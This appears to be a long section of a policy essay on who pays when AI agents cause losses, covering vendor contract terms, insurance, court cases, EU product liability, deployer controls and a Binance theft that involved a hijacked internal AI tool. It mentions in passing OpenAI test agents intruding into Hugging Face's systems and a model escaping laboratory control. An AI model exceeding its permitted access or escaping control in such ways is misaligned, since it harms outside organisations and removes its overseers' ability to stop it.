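Legislators divide responsibility largely by the kind of harm. They assign model makers the dangers that could affect thousands of people at once and that no single customer could detect, such as help with weapons. Providers and deployers share responsibility for decisions that can deprive somebody of a job or a loan. This division is reasonable, since each company gets the risks it is best placed to see, but it leaves out a great many ordinary agents. If the retailer's agent leaks no personal data but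 refunds 500 tables that arrived in perfect condition, neither the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems nor any of the three state laws on frontier developers applies, and the retailer is left with its contract with the software firm.

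## Who pays when an AI agent causes a loss

The retailer's contract with the software firm and the software firm's contract with its model supplier are probably both standard forms, which few small companies can negotiate. The published standard terms for business customers of OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft all make the customer responsible for what it does with the model, as Nadella's rule requires. The terms also limit what the companies owe the customer, which his rule does not require.

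### What the sellers promise

In the May 2025 edition of its Services Agreement, OpenAI warranted that its services would match their documentation "in all material respects" and otherwise supplied them "as is". The current edition took effect on 1 January 2026, according to ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks companies' terms, so a customer with a dispute would need to check whether the edition it signed contains the same warranty.

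Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, which ConductAtlas dates to 17 June 2025, contain no promise about quality. Anthropic supplies Claude "as is" and disclaims any warranty that its outputs are accurate or complete. In an undated edition of its Customer Agreement, Microsoft warrants that each online service will meet its service level agreement, which usually covers uptime. An agent that was always available would probably meet that agreement even if it refunded the wrong people every day.

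Anthropic's terms fairly clearly prevent a customer from relying on the system card instead, because they "constitute the parties' entire understanding" and system cards are not among the documents they list. A bank that chose Claude because Anthropic rated its alignment risk "very low" would therefore struggle to enforce that rating as a contract term.

All three companies make the customer responsible for agents, though in different words. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November, make customers "responsible for actions" taken by the agents the company calls "dots". Customers must also set suitable limits, review what the agents do and watch their own accounts for mistaken payments. ConductAtlas recorded these duties as a change made on 30 September, ten days before Nadella published his essay.

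The August 2026 version of Microsoft's *For Online Services* makes the customer responsible for the "design, development and use" of any agent it creates with Microsoft's AI services. Microsoft's *Summary of Changes* (2026) lists edits to the same group of terms in May, July, August and November, most of which Microsoft describes as clarifications. The terms in force when a customer subscribes apply until the subscription renews, so two companies with the same agent may have slightly different contracts.

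Anthropic's commercial terms cover agents only indirectly. The customer is responsible for "all activity under its account" and must evaluate outputs before using them, which includes deciding whether a person should review them. A customer can easily check a draft letter before sending it, but an agent's requests often take effect at once, so the customer has to build the evaluation into the harness or the payment system.

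| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version | Services Agreement of January 2026, service terms of November 2026 | June 2025 | Customer Agreement, undated; online terms of August 2026 |
| Promise about quality | Matches the documentation (May 2025 wording) | None | Meets the service level agreement |
| Who is responsible for an agent | The customer | The customer, through its account | The customer, if it creates the agent |
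| Claims the seller will cover | Intellectual property | Intellectual property | Intellectual property |
| Claims the customer must cover | Those over its applications, content or forbidden uses (May 2025 wording) | Those over its inputs or forbidden uses | Those alleging that its use breaks the law or harms a third party |
| Most the seller pays for other losses | 12 months' fees | 12 months' fees | 12 months' fees |

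The two rows on claims describe indemnities, which are promises to cover another party's losses from specified claims. If a photographer sues the retailer because the agent reproduced her picture, all three companies may defend the retailer and pay any judgment. They make no such promise if a customer sues because the agent sent her address to a stranger.

Even the copyright protection has conditions that a customer using an agent can easily breach. OpenAI withdraws it if the customer ignored or switched off relevant safety features, or used the output "in combination with products or services not provided by" OpenAI. Anthropic has a similar exclusion for combinations. An agent is built to connect a model with other software, so a strict reading of these exclusions could remove much of the protection. Microsoft requires customers to leave its filters alone and, for products they can configure,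 to put specified safeguards in place.

The customer's indemnities are wider. If someone sues Microsoft because a customer's agent harmed them, Microsoft can ask the customer to defend the case and pay the judgment, and the liability cap does not limit that payment. For uses in which a failure could kill or seriously injure someone or damage property, the customer must cover even claims alleging that Microsoft designed the service negligently.

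Customers who try new features get the least protection. Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* limit the company's liability for beta services to $1,000 or the past year's fees, whichever is lower, and offer no indemnity. OpenAI also excludes beta services from its indemnities. Companies often release agent features in beta first, when the features' faults are least well known.

Hiring the seller's own engineers may not help either. SAMexpert's *Microsoft Product Terms Update August 2026* (2026) reports that Microsoft extended its warranty disclaimer from free consulting work to everything its consultants deliver under its standard terms. A retailer that paid Microsoft to build a refund agent could therefore get no warranty on it.

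### The $160,000 error under these terms

The hypothetical marketplace whose agent paid $160,000 in mistaken refunds would first have to show that its AI provider broke a promise. Anthropic's terms include no promise about quality. Under Microsoft's terms, the service was running normally, so Microsoft broke no promise. OpenAI's documentation warranty gives the marketplace a slightly stronger basis for a claim, but it would have to find a statement in the documentation that the model's behaviour contradicted. If a court upholds the disclaimer, the marketplace recovers nothing.

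If the marketplace proves a breach, the seller could still argue that the loss was indirect, because the model produced only a request and the marketplace chose to connect the model to a payment system. All three companies exclude indirect losses, and ConductAtlas quotes the exclusion from OpenAI's current agreement. Lawyers argue over the distinction between direct and indirect losses in almost every large software dispute, although money paid out by mistake seems like a direct loss.

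The cap comes next. If the marketplace paid $60,000 for the model over the previous 12 months, it can recover at most $60,000:

deployer's share = loss − the smaller of (proven direct loss, cap) = $160,000 − $60,000 = $100,000

The marketplace therefore bears at least $100,000 of the loss, or the full $160,000 if the disclaimer holds. It can ask the people who received the 320 mistaken refunds to return the money, and some of them will.

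A cap tied to fees also falls with the price of the model. If the marketplace switched to a model at a twentieth of the price, the cap would drop to $3,000, although the new agent could pay out money just as fast. A company that uses Fable 5 through Copilot is under Anthropic's terms but pays Microsoft, so it is unclear which fees would set the cap.

OpenAI's May 2025 terms and Microsoft's agreement remove the liability cap for gross negligence or wilful misconduct. Anthropic's terms make an exception only for indemnities, but California law, which governs those terms for most customers outside Europe, does not let a company limit its liability for deliberate harm. The marketplace would need evidence of what the maker knew, and the maker holds most of it. OpenAI and Anthropic also send disputes to private arbitration, so few cases like this one will produce a public judgment that other deployers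 can use.

If Anthropic noticed the runaway refunds and suspended the marketplace's access, it would owe nothing for business lost during the suspension. This clause is easier to defend than the others because a model maker that had to pay for every false alarm would hesitate to use its brake.

Large customers can negotiate better terms, such as a higher cap for data breaches, but the retailer probably can't. It also has no contract with the model maker, so its claim is against the software firm, which may cap its liability at the price of a year's subscription to its customer-service application. If that price is $12,000 and the same fault affects 50 retailers, the software firm could owe them up to $600,000 in total. It could recover only up to the cap in its own contract with the company that sold it the model.

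### What insurance would cover

The marketplace's ordinary insurance would probably not cover the mistaken refunds. Crime insurance covers theft and fraud, but nobody stole this money. Cyber insurance usually requires an intrusion or a failed system, whereas the agent was working and had permission to pay. General liability insurance covers injury to other people and damage to their property, but the marketplace lost its own money.

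The answer changes if the refunds came out of the sellers' accounts, as they do on many marketplaces. The sellers would demand their $160,000 back, and professional liability insurance, which covers mistakes in a company's services, might pay them unless the policy excludes AI claims. In 2025 the American insurer W. R. Berkley drew up an exclusion for professional and directors' liability policies that bars practically any claim arising from the use of AI. In January 2026 Verisk, whose standard wordings many American insurers adopt, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. Insurers choose whether to add these clauses, so a deployer has to read its policy at each renewal.

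Insurers worry most about many claims arriving together. They can price the risk that one marketplace sets up its agent badly, because most other marketplaces won't have the same loss that year. A fault in a widely used model could hit thousands of policyholders in the same week. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon told the Financial Times in November 2025 that the industry could absorb a loss of several hundred million dollars at one company, but not thousands of simultaneous losses caused by one AI supplier's mistake.

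Specialist insurers have started to cover AI risks that other insurers exclude. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018. In 2025 the Canadian firm Armilla launched a policy, underwritten at Lloyd's of London, that pays when an AI tool performs materially worse than it did when the insurer assessed it. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up, audits agents against its own standard before they can be insured. Early in 2026 the voice-AI company ElevenLabs announced insurance for its agents on that basis.

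A performance policy suits a gradual decline better than a sudden accident. If the marketplace's agent normally makes errors in 1% of refunds, 16 bad minutes might barely change its average for the year. The marketplace would want a policy that pays for a single event. It should ask whether the policy covers its own losses as well as claims by others, and what happens to the coverage after a model update, since the insurer assessed the old model.

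An insurer that pays the marketplace can try to recover the money from the model maker. But the insurer takes over only the rights the marketplace had, so the same disclaimer and cap apply to its claim. Insurance spreads the deployer's loss among other deployers through their premiums, and under these contracts, little of the loss reaches the maker.

### When somebody outside the contract sues

A liability cap binds only the companies that agreed to it, not a customer of the retailer who never saw the contract. Courts have also been unsympathetic to deployers that blame their software.

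In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, decided in February 2024, a tribunal ordered the airline to pay a customer about C$812, including interest and fees, because its chatbot had misinformed him. Jake Moffatt had asked the chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved relatives, and it told him he could buy a full-price ticket and claim the discount within 90 days. Another page of the airline's website explained that its policy did not allow this. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what the chatbot told him, which the tribunal took to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this argument and found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate.

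The decision came from a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia and does not bind other courts, but many of them would probably accept its reasoning, which is ordinary. A company is responsible for the information on its website, and a customer has no reason to trust one page more than another. Moffatt did not have to find out who had built the chatbot.

In *Mobley v. Workday*, the defendant is the supplier of software that employers use to screen job applicants. Derek Mobley applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's software, was rejected each time, and sued Workday for discrimination based on race, age and disability. In July 2024 a federal judge in California let much of the case proceed on the theory that employers had delegated part of their hiring decisions to Workday, which could make it their agent under discrimination law. In May 2025 the judge allowed other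 applicants over 40 to join the age claim. Workday denies that its software discriminates, and neither ruling decided whether it does.

If Mobley's theory succeeds, a software firm could be liable for decisions its customers handed over to it, though the customers would remain liable too. The theory fits application builders better than model makers. Workday supplied a tool for rejecting or advancing candidates, whereas OpenAI supplies a general model and may not know that anyone uses it for hiring.

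California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, also bars defendants that developed, modified or used an AI system from defending themselves by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The law does not create a new kind of liability. Defendants can still argue that their system did not cause the harm, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that another company was more at fault. A deployer and a model maker sued together will therefore tend to blame each other.

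Their contract can then undo part of the court's decision. Suppose a court finds OpenAI mostly at fault for an injury caused through the software firm's application, and OpenAI pays the victim. Under the May 2025 terms, OpenAI could ask the software firm to reimburse it, because the claim related to a customer's application. American courts are often reluctant to make one company pay for another's negligence unless the contract is explicit, as Microsoft's clause on high-risk uses is.

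Public authorities can sue an AI maker without being its customers. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, four days after Nadella's essay, and Florida had sued in June. According to Bernard and Hendrix, the states allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. OpenAI points to the protections it has built for younger users. The cases concern a consumer product and are at an early stage, but they rest on the idea that a maker can be liable for the assurance itself. The Adams lawsuit would extend that idea to a partner accused of approving a release.

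If the states succeed, model makers may write more cautious assurances. That would help if the makers admitted more of what they don't know, but if their lawyers removed every claim specific enough to be wrong, deployers would have even less to check.

### The EU's new product liability rules

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI systems, as a product, and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused her damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

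Proving a defect in a model would normally be very difficult, but the directive makes it easier. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court can also presume a defect or a causal link that the claimant has shown to be likely.

Suppose a family buys an agent to tidy its computer, and the agent permanently deletes ten years of photographs. The directive covers destroyed data that people do not use professionally, so the family could claim the cost of recovering the files from the company that made the agent. If a defect in the model caused the deletion, the model maker could be liable as the manufacturer of a component. Neither company can use a contract to exclude or cap what it owes the family.

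| Loss | Covered by the directive? |
|---|---|
| An AI-controlled heater injures a tenant | Yes |
| An agent deletes a family's photographs | Yes |
| An agent deletes a company's customer database | No, because the data are professional |
| An agent pays $160,000 in mistaken refunds | No, because companies cannot claim and the loss is purely financial |
| An agent leaks 4,000 customers' addresses | Not by itself, though data protection law allows claims |
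| A screening tool rejects older applicants | Not by itself, though discrimination law may apply |

The directive therefore protects people from manufacturers but does almost nothing for deployers, and may even add to their risks. A company can become liable as a manufacturer if it sells a product under its own name or substantially modifies one outside the original manufacturer's control. A software firm that builds a commercial agent on a free open-weight model may be the only company the victim can sue, because the directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity.

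Companies can still largely decide by contract which of them bears the final cost. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a second directive to help people harmed by carelessness with AI sue those responsible, who could have included deployers. It withdrew the proposal in 2025, so those claims still depend on each country's law.

### Why it helps if both companies take care

Economists have a simple way to compare these arrangements. Let x be what the model maker spends on care, such as better tests, and y what the deployer spends, such as limits on payments. The probability of an accident, p(x,y), depends on both, and an accident costs L. Society would like to minimise

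x + y + p(x,y) × L

Take invented figures, with L at $1 million and each company choosing between no care and one fixed amount of it.

| Who takes care | Cost of care | Risk of accident | Expected loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | $0 | 10% | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Maker only | $20,000 | 6% | $60,000 | $80,000 |
| Deployer only | $10,000 | 4% | $40,000 | $50,000 |
| Both | $30,000 | 1% | $10,000 | $40,000 |

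The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in 1970 that the law should often place the cost of accidents on whoever can avoid them most cheaply. Here that is the deployer, which reduces the risk more than the maker does and spends half as much. This is a reasonable argument for the strictest form of Nadella's rule.

But if the deployer bears all the liability, the maker gains nothing by spending $20,000 on care, so it doesn't. The deployer still spends $10,000 on care because that reduces its expected losses by $60,000. The total expected cost is $50,000, which is $10,000 more than if both took care. If the maker bears all the liability, it takes care but the deployer has no reason to, and the total rises to $80,000.

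With these figures, splitting the loss equally gives the maker too little reason to take care. When the deployer is already careful, the maker's care cuts the risk from 4% to 1%, which lowers the expected loss by $30,000. The maker would keep only half of that saving, or $15,000, but its care costs $20,000. It needs to bear at least two-thirds of the loss. The deployer needs to bear at least a fifth, because its care costs $10,000 and saves $50,000 when the maker is careful. Both companies therefore take care only if the maker's share is between about 67% and 80%.

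A court could reach the same result by asking who was at fault. If the maker pays the whole loss whenever it fails to take reasonable care, and the deployer pays otherwise, being careful is cheaper for both. Amodei's proposal to divide responsibility by fault would work roughly like this. But the court would have to know what reasonable care costs and whether the maker took it, which is hard when nobody agrees on how much testing is enough.

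The companies could also agree on it themselves. The deployer would gain $30,000 from the maker's care, so it could pay the maker $20,000 for that care and still be $10,000 better off. But it would need a way to check that the maker had done the work. A single deployer would also prefer to let other customers pay, since better testing improves the model for all of them.

That last point strengthens the case for the maker taking care. Suppose 100 deployers use the same model for similar work, and the maker's $20,000 protects all of them. The maker's care then costs $200 per deployer. The total per deployer falls to $20,200 when both sides take care, compared with $50,000 when only the deployers do, so leaving everything to the deployers wastes almost $3 million across all 100. The deployers' care is still needed, because the total would be $60,200 each if only the maker took care.

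The maker also needs a much smaller share of the liability to change its behaviour. Taking care now saves $3 million in expected losses, so the maker would spend the $20,000 if it bore even 0.7% of them. A cap of $60,000 on each $1 million accident leaves it with 6%, which is more than enough. The disclaimer, by contrast, reduces its share to nothing. For customers who pay only $2,000 a year, the cap would also be too low, since the maker would spend $20,000 on care to save just $6,000.

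Real makers spend far more than $20,000 on safety and have many more than 100 customers. They also have reputations to protect, so they would take some care even without liability. The arithmetic still suggests a modest change to Microsoft's own terms. The company could keep the cap, perhaps with a minimum for small customers, and stop disclaiming liability for faults in MAI models that it knew about but did not disclose.

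## Whether deployers can carry the responsibility

Making deployers pay for the losses their agents cause will make them more careful only if they can be. A company needs to know which agents it runs, what each one may do, what each one has done and how to stop it. Surveys from 2026 suggest that many companies lack some of this knowledge, though security software vendors paid for some of these surveys and benefit when companies look unprepared.

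### What companies have in place

The best figures on stopping an AI system are in ISACA's *AI Pulse Poll reveals rampant uncertainty on enterprise landscape* (2026). ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors, security staff and similar specialists, polled more than 3,400 of them and published the first results in March. It sells training and certificates but not shutdown tools, so it has only a mild interest in alarming people. In the poll, 56% did not know how quickly their organisation could halt an AI system after a security incident, and 32% believed it would take an hour at most. Among European respondents, 59% did not know.

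Only 12% of respondents told ISACA that their organisation had a documented shutdown process and tested it regularly. Another 39% did not know whether a documented process existed, according to IDM's *Most AI Initiatives miss Expected ROI*. An auditor may not know how long a shutdown takes even if an engineer in the same organisation does, and the poll covered all kinds of AI systems, not just agents. But the 12% is still hard to dismiss, because a shutdown test is probably inadequate if nobody in audit or security has heard of it.

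A smaller survey gives more detail on the other three abilities. The research firm Enterprise Management Associates questioned 202 IT and security leaders for Cequence, which sells security for the interfaces that connect programs. SecureWorld's *Enterprises Say Their AI Agents Are Secure; the Data Say Otherwise* (2026) reported the results on 31 August.

| Shortcoming | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
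| Cannot reliably list all their agents | 47% |
| Give agents broader access than the task needs, or follow no consistent process | 67% |
| Do not check an agent's authority at the moment it acts | 66% |
| Cannot easily produce a full record of one agent's past 30 days | 46% |
| Need hours and manual work to contain an agent that exceeds its task | 55% |

All of these figures serve Cequence's interests, so they may be too high. Even if the true shares were half as large, almost a quarter of companies would still be unable to list their agents, and a third would be giving agents too much access. In the same survey, 94% of respondents were at least somewhat confident that their agents had no more access than they needed. The contrast also helps Cequence's marketing, but the same people gave both answers.

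A Cloud Security Alliance survey of 418 IT and security staff, conducted in January 2026, deserves more skepticism. Token Security, which sells software for discovering agents, paid for the survey and helped write the questions. The main finding was that 82% of companies had agents they did not know about, and these are roughly the companies Token would sell to. The Paypers' *CSA survey finds 82% of enterprises have unknown AI agents* notes that 68% of respondents were nevertheless confident that they could monitor their agents.

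Large financial firms ought to do better, since their supervisors already expect them to check vendors and validate models, but they also have more AI to control. The UK government's *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan* cites a 2024 survey in which about 75% of financial firms used AI, whereas a survey of the whole economy in early 2025 found 16%. In the economy-wide survey, larger firms were more than twice as likely to use AI as smaller ones. In June 2026 the Cloud Security Alliance found that 62% of financial firms had deployed agents, and CIO Dive reports that 93% of those firms let the agents act autonomously.

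Experience with older software has not fully prepared these firms. *BoE told 'human-in-the-loop' model is breaking down as AI scales* (Jakubowski, 2026) reports that firms told the Bank of England in February that their usual validation methods were under strain as agents moved into core processes. The headline figure in American Banker's *72% of banks lack AI model 'kill switches,' failure reporting* is worse, though it does not separate large banks from small ones. Sumeet Chabria, a consultant and former Bank of America executive, told the paper that "a kill switch you haven't tested in production isn't a control". By that standard, ISACA's 12% is the most relevant figure.

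A bank can at least assign people to the problem. Small firms hardly appear in this research, because the surveys cover people who work in security or audit, and a furniture retailer may employ nobody in either. The retailer will probably have whatever controls its software firm turned on.

### The Binance theft

On 29 October 2026 thieves took about $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange, in an attack that included hijacking one of its AI tools. The FBI blamed a North Korean group, and North Korea denied the accusation. Binance published its initial findings on 3 November and has hired an outside security company to check them.

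The attackers spent months targeting the engineers who maintained Binance's wallets, the systems that hold cryptocurrency and sign transfers. Muncaster (2026), in *Fake Interview of Software Engineer Led to Binance Mega-Heist*, describes how one engineer clicked on a search advertisement in June and installed a doctored developer tool. Binance noticed, replaced the computer and changed the engineer's credentials, but the attackers had learned who worked on the wallets. In September, a fake recruiter persuaded another engineer to download an interview "assignment" onto a work computer. The assignment contained malware that Binance's security software missed.

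On 20 October the attackers used that computer and an internal AI tool to take over the machines of two wallet engineers. One machine held a token for deploying new programs on Binance's servers. Nine days later the attackers logged in to the other machine, used the stolen credentials to deploy their own program, and began moving money.

Binance listed "compromised internal AI tooling" among the attackers' techniques (quoted in Greig, 2026, *Binance CEO says ‘months-long campaign’ led to $6.3 billion theft*). Neither Greig nor Muncaster reports which model the tool used, or whether the attackers tricked the model or used the tool's existing connections. Binance has since rebuilt the tool and its access controls, which suggests that access was at least part of the problem. If the tool accepted orders from anyone logged in as the engineer, a better-aligned model might not have helped, since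 the orders would have seemed to come from a colleague.

Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, thought this tool was the only new part of the theft. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, he listed the other steps as a poisoned package manager, a fake recruiter, a malicious file, reused credentials and an overly broad deployment permission. "None of it required a model," he said. He argued that security experts had spent years asking what hackers could do with AI, but had seldom asked what they could do with the victim's AI. Segal is persuasive about what the attack required, but the attackers may still have used AI to write the malware or invent the recruiter. His company sells software that looks for suspicious activity on Zoom calls, but instead of detection he recommended running unfamiliar code in a disposable virtual machine,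 which costs nothing.

Binance, as the deployer, was responsible for nearly every control that failed. It decided what engineers could run on their work computers, what the AI tool could reach, who could deploy programs near the wallets and how long a credential lasted. A model maker could not have set any of these limits or known that a token on one engineer's laptop could be used to reach billions of dollars.

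The timing also complicates Nadella's image of a brake. Stopping the AI tool on the night of the theft would have achieved nothing, because the attackers had finished with it nine days earlier. Binance needed a way to stop transfers from the wallets. The first transfers moved almost $400 million in four minutes, and an internal alert then notified staff. Most of the money left after that. Suspending withdrawals did not stop every transfer, and Binance had no procedure for revoking the attackers' authorisations, so it had to invent one during the theft, according to The Straits Times' *Binance hackers used fake job interview in US$6.3 billion attack* (2026). The last transfer came three hours and 51 minutes after the first, so Binance lost an average of about $27 million a minute.

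Binance is a large firm that had detected and blocked 57 suspected North Korean attacks in 2026. It still promised to repay everyone whose funds were stolen, which is the form of responsibility that matters most to customers. Few deployers could do that. A retailer that lost a comparable share of its customers' money would probably go bankrupt, and its customers would get very little from a rule that made it responsible.

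### What only the deployer knows

Two retailers can use the same model and need opposite settings. One sells €15 lampshades and would rather refund every doubtful claim than pay an employee to read it. The other sells €4,000 dining tables and wants a person to look at each photograph. The model maker cannot know which retailer it is serving, and neither retailer could easily describe what it wants in a form that covers every case. Similarly, only the deployer knows the details of its data and permissions, such as that a folder called "old" contains salaries.

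The deployer can also act sooner than the model maker. It can freeze its own payments without contacting anyone. Before withdrawing a model, its maker has to learn that something is wrong, decide whether the model is at fault and consider every other customer. In the Binance theft, even a helpful supplier would have spent the first four minutes learning about the problem.

The deployer chose to give the job to an agent and keeps the money this saves. If it can blame the model maker for every failure, it has little reason to ask whether the agent needs access to all 4,000 customers or whether the job needs an agent at all. Customers also benefit from having one obvious company to complain to, as the passenger who sued Air Canada over its chatbot did.

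A deployer can restrict what a model does without understanding how it works. A limit of one refund per order works whether the model's error came from a misread request, a deceptive prompt or bad training. This is the best part of Nadella's argument, because deployers would be controlling their own business, which they do understand.

### What the deployer cannot see or demand

A deployer usually deals with one supplier and knows little about the companies behind it. *Understanding Accountability in Algorithmic Supply Chains* (Jennifer Cobbe, Michael Veale and Jatinder Singh, 2023) calls the limit of what a deployer can see the "accountability horizon". The paper argues that such a system depends on several companies together, so there may be no single company that controls enough of it to answer for the whole. The furniture retailer knows its software firm, but it may not know that the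 firm changed models last week, and it doesn't know what OpenAI changed in training.

People further up the chain often assume somebody else will deal with harm. David Gray Widder and Dawn Nafus interviewed 27 AI engineers for *Dislocated Accountabilities in the "AI Supply Chain"* (2023). Many felt the questions in responsible-AI guidelines were outside their power or their job. They built one module and could not say how others would use it. Nadella's rule prevents the last company in the chain from giving the same excuse, but it may give the engineers another reason to think harm is the customer's problem.

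The retailer also has little bargaining power. If it asks its software firm for a pause button and a copy of the logs, the firm can refuse, and the retailer can only threaten to leave. That threat might work if competing firms advertised their pause buttons. A bank that spends millions can write its demands into a contract, so it can follow the same rule much more easily than a shop can.

Thousands of deployers would also repeat much of each other's work. If 5,000 companies each spent 80 hours testing a new model before using it, the total would be 400,000 hours, or more than 200 years of work for one full-time employee. The next model may arrive within two months. Some of this testing is worth repeating because each company has its own tools and data. The rest, such as checking whether the model obeys instructions hidden in a document, could be done once by people who are good at it.

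Even diligent testing will miss rare faults. Suppose a model does something seriously wrong in one complaint out of 100,000, and a retailer handles 2,000 complaints a year:

expected failures per retailer per year = 2,000 ÷ 100,000 = 0.02

The retailer would see such a failure about once in 50 years, but 5,000 retailers with the same agent would see about 100 a year between them. Each affected retailer would probably treat its case as a freak accident, and only a company that could see all 100 would recognise a fault in the model. Perhaps no company can see them all when retailers buy the model through a host that keeps their prompts from the model maker.

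A refund limit that holds each failure to €500 would keep the industry's total loss from the 100 failures to at most €50,000 a year, which it can absorb. The limit doesn't help if each failure publishes a customer database, and in that case somebody needs to find the common cause.

Faults also pass from a base model into products that look unrelated. *AI Supply Chains* (Aspen Hopkins, Sarah Cen and colleagues, 2025) shows that design choices in a base model affect the products other companies make by fine-tuning it, and that explanations lose accuracy as companies pass them along. A deployer that buys applications from two software firms could still be exposed to the same mistake by one model maker. British financial authorities set up a forum that planned to study the risks of relying on a few outside model providers, according to Crowdfund Insider's *Bank of England and PRA Set Out Roadmap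 for Responsible AI Adoption* (2026).

These are strong objections to making the deployer solely responsible, but much weaker objections to requiring it to set limits. A retailer that cannot inspect a model has even more reason to cap its refunds. But someone else has to look for the faults the retailer cannot see.

### The charge that the advice serves Microsoft

Nadella tells companies to buy, or at least build, the kinds of control that Microsoft sells, including identity checks, monitoring and containers. Microsoft's *80% of Fortune 500 use active AI agents* (2026) had already said in February that companies needed a central registry of agents and consistently enforced access controls.

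The advice also weakens the model makers that supply Microsoft. If companies treat every model as something to contain and replace, models become interchangeable and the company that sells the surrounding system keeps more of the profit. Unhyped AI made this criticism of Nadella's June essay, warning that a platform open to many models can still become "a toll road". Nadella ends his October essay by arguing that the most trustworthy system will be the one that "enables us to trust the model the least". Customers who follow that advice have to trust the maker of the controls more, and for many companies that maker is Microsoft.

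But Nadella's advice can serve Microsoft's interest and still be correct. Its principles are half a century old, and bank supervisors and independent security engineers, who have no container to sell, give much the same advice. Unhyped AI, whose author advises companies on AI, concedes that Microsoft's interest does not invalidate the June argument and even says it makes the argument more compelling. That goes a little far, because a motive is not evidence for a conclusion, but Microsoft's interest does explain why it is likely to keep building these tools.

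Microsoft's interest is more likely to have influenced what Nadella left out. He writes at length about the limits customers should place around models, and he wants companies to disclose which controls failed after an incident. But he does not mention what a host owes its customers, or who should pay when a control that Microsoft sold them fails. Under his rule, the customer would be responsible for anything that escaped from Microsoft's container.

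Microsoft could answer the charge by accepting more liability for its controls. Model makers have a fair reason to be cautious about warranties, because nobody can guarantee what a frontier model will do. But Nadella wants controls to be "deterministic", meaning that the same rule always gives the same result, and a company can reasonably guarantee a container that works that way. Microsoft could promise to cover the loss, up to a sum well above the customer's annual fees, if its container permits an action the customer's policy forbade. The promise would cost little if the product works. Refusing to make it would suggest that Microsoft has less confidence in the product than Nadella's essay implies.

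Openness to rivals would also be useful evidence, and Microsoft's record is mixed but not bad. Its controls for administrators covered OpenAI's coding agent from the start, and Nvidia is building on the container. But customers need an expensive licence to use all of the controls that reduce an agent's access as its risk rises. Customers should also be able to move their permissions and logs to Amazon or Google in a form that still works. A commenter on Unhyped AI's essay proposed a harder test, which is whether Microsoft could help a customer replace Microsoft within three months.

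Microsoft could also publish the failures of its own controls promptly and in detail, as Nadella asks of others. A company that only wanted to sell containers would rather publicise the failures of models. Customers could use this evidence to judge how far to rely on Microsoft's products, though it wouldn't reveal what Nadella was thinking when he wrote the essay.

### Which harms deployers can limit

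Deployer controls work best when the company can define the harm in advance in terms a computer can check, such as an amount of money, a list of files or an address outside the company. They work badly when each step looks normal, and hardly at all when the harm happens on somebody else's computers.

| Harm | What the deployer can do | Who else has to act |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong payments | Cap them, delay them and recover some | Builder, if the deployer cannot set the caps |
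| Leaked customer data | Restrict what the agent can read and send | Builder, and host if it stores the data |
| An outsider takes over the company's own AI tool | Limit what the tool can reach, and revoke its access | Builder, if another company made the tool |
| Code with a hidden flaw | Test and review it, with uncertain results | Model maker |
| Another customer misuses the same model | Almost nothing | Model maker and host |
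| Thieves steal the model's weights | Nothing | Model maker and host |
| A dangerous model escapes control inside a laboratory | Nothing | Model maker and governments |

Wrong payments are the easiest case because the company can count them and often get some of the money back. Leaks are harder because the retailer cannot retrieve an address once it has leaked, so almost all of the protection has to be in place before the agent starts. For example, the retailer can let an agent handling one order see only that customer's address, which limits a leak to one record instead of 4,000.

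Most of these controls don't catch hidden flaws in code. An agent can write a program that works but contains a weakness while using only the files it is allowed to use, staying inside its container and leaving a complete log. The company has to find the weakness by reviewing the code, and reviewers miss many flaws even in code written by people. For this risk, the model maker's work to train a reliable model matters more than the deployer's limits on access.

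A deployer cannot prevent other customers from misusing the model. Even if a bank contains its own agents perfectly, a criminal could buy access to the same model and use it to attack the bank. Only the model maker or the host can refuse to serve the criminal. If thieves steal the weights, the maker and host lose that option too, because the thieves can run the model on their own machines without filters or logs, and no one else can switch it off.

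Least privilege also gives a deployer some protection against other organizations' agents, because it slows intruders. A bank that has limited its own agents' access may lose less when an outside agent breaks in. Hugging Face could defend its systems and disclose the intrusion when OpenAI's test agents attacked it in July. But it had not deployed the agents and had no contract covering them, and only OpenAI had an emergency brake that could stop the test.
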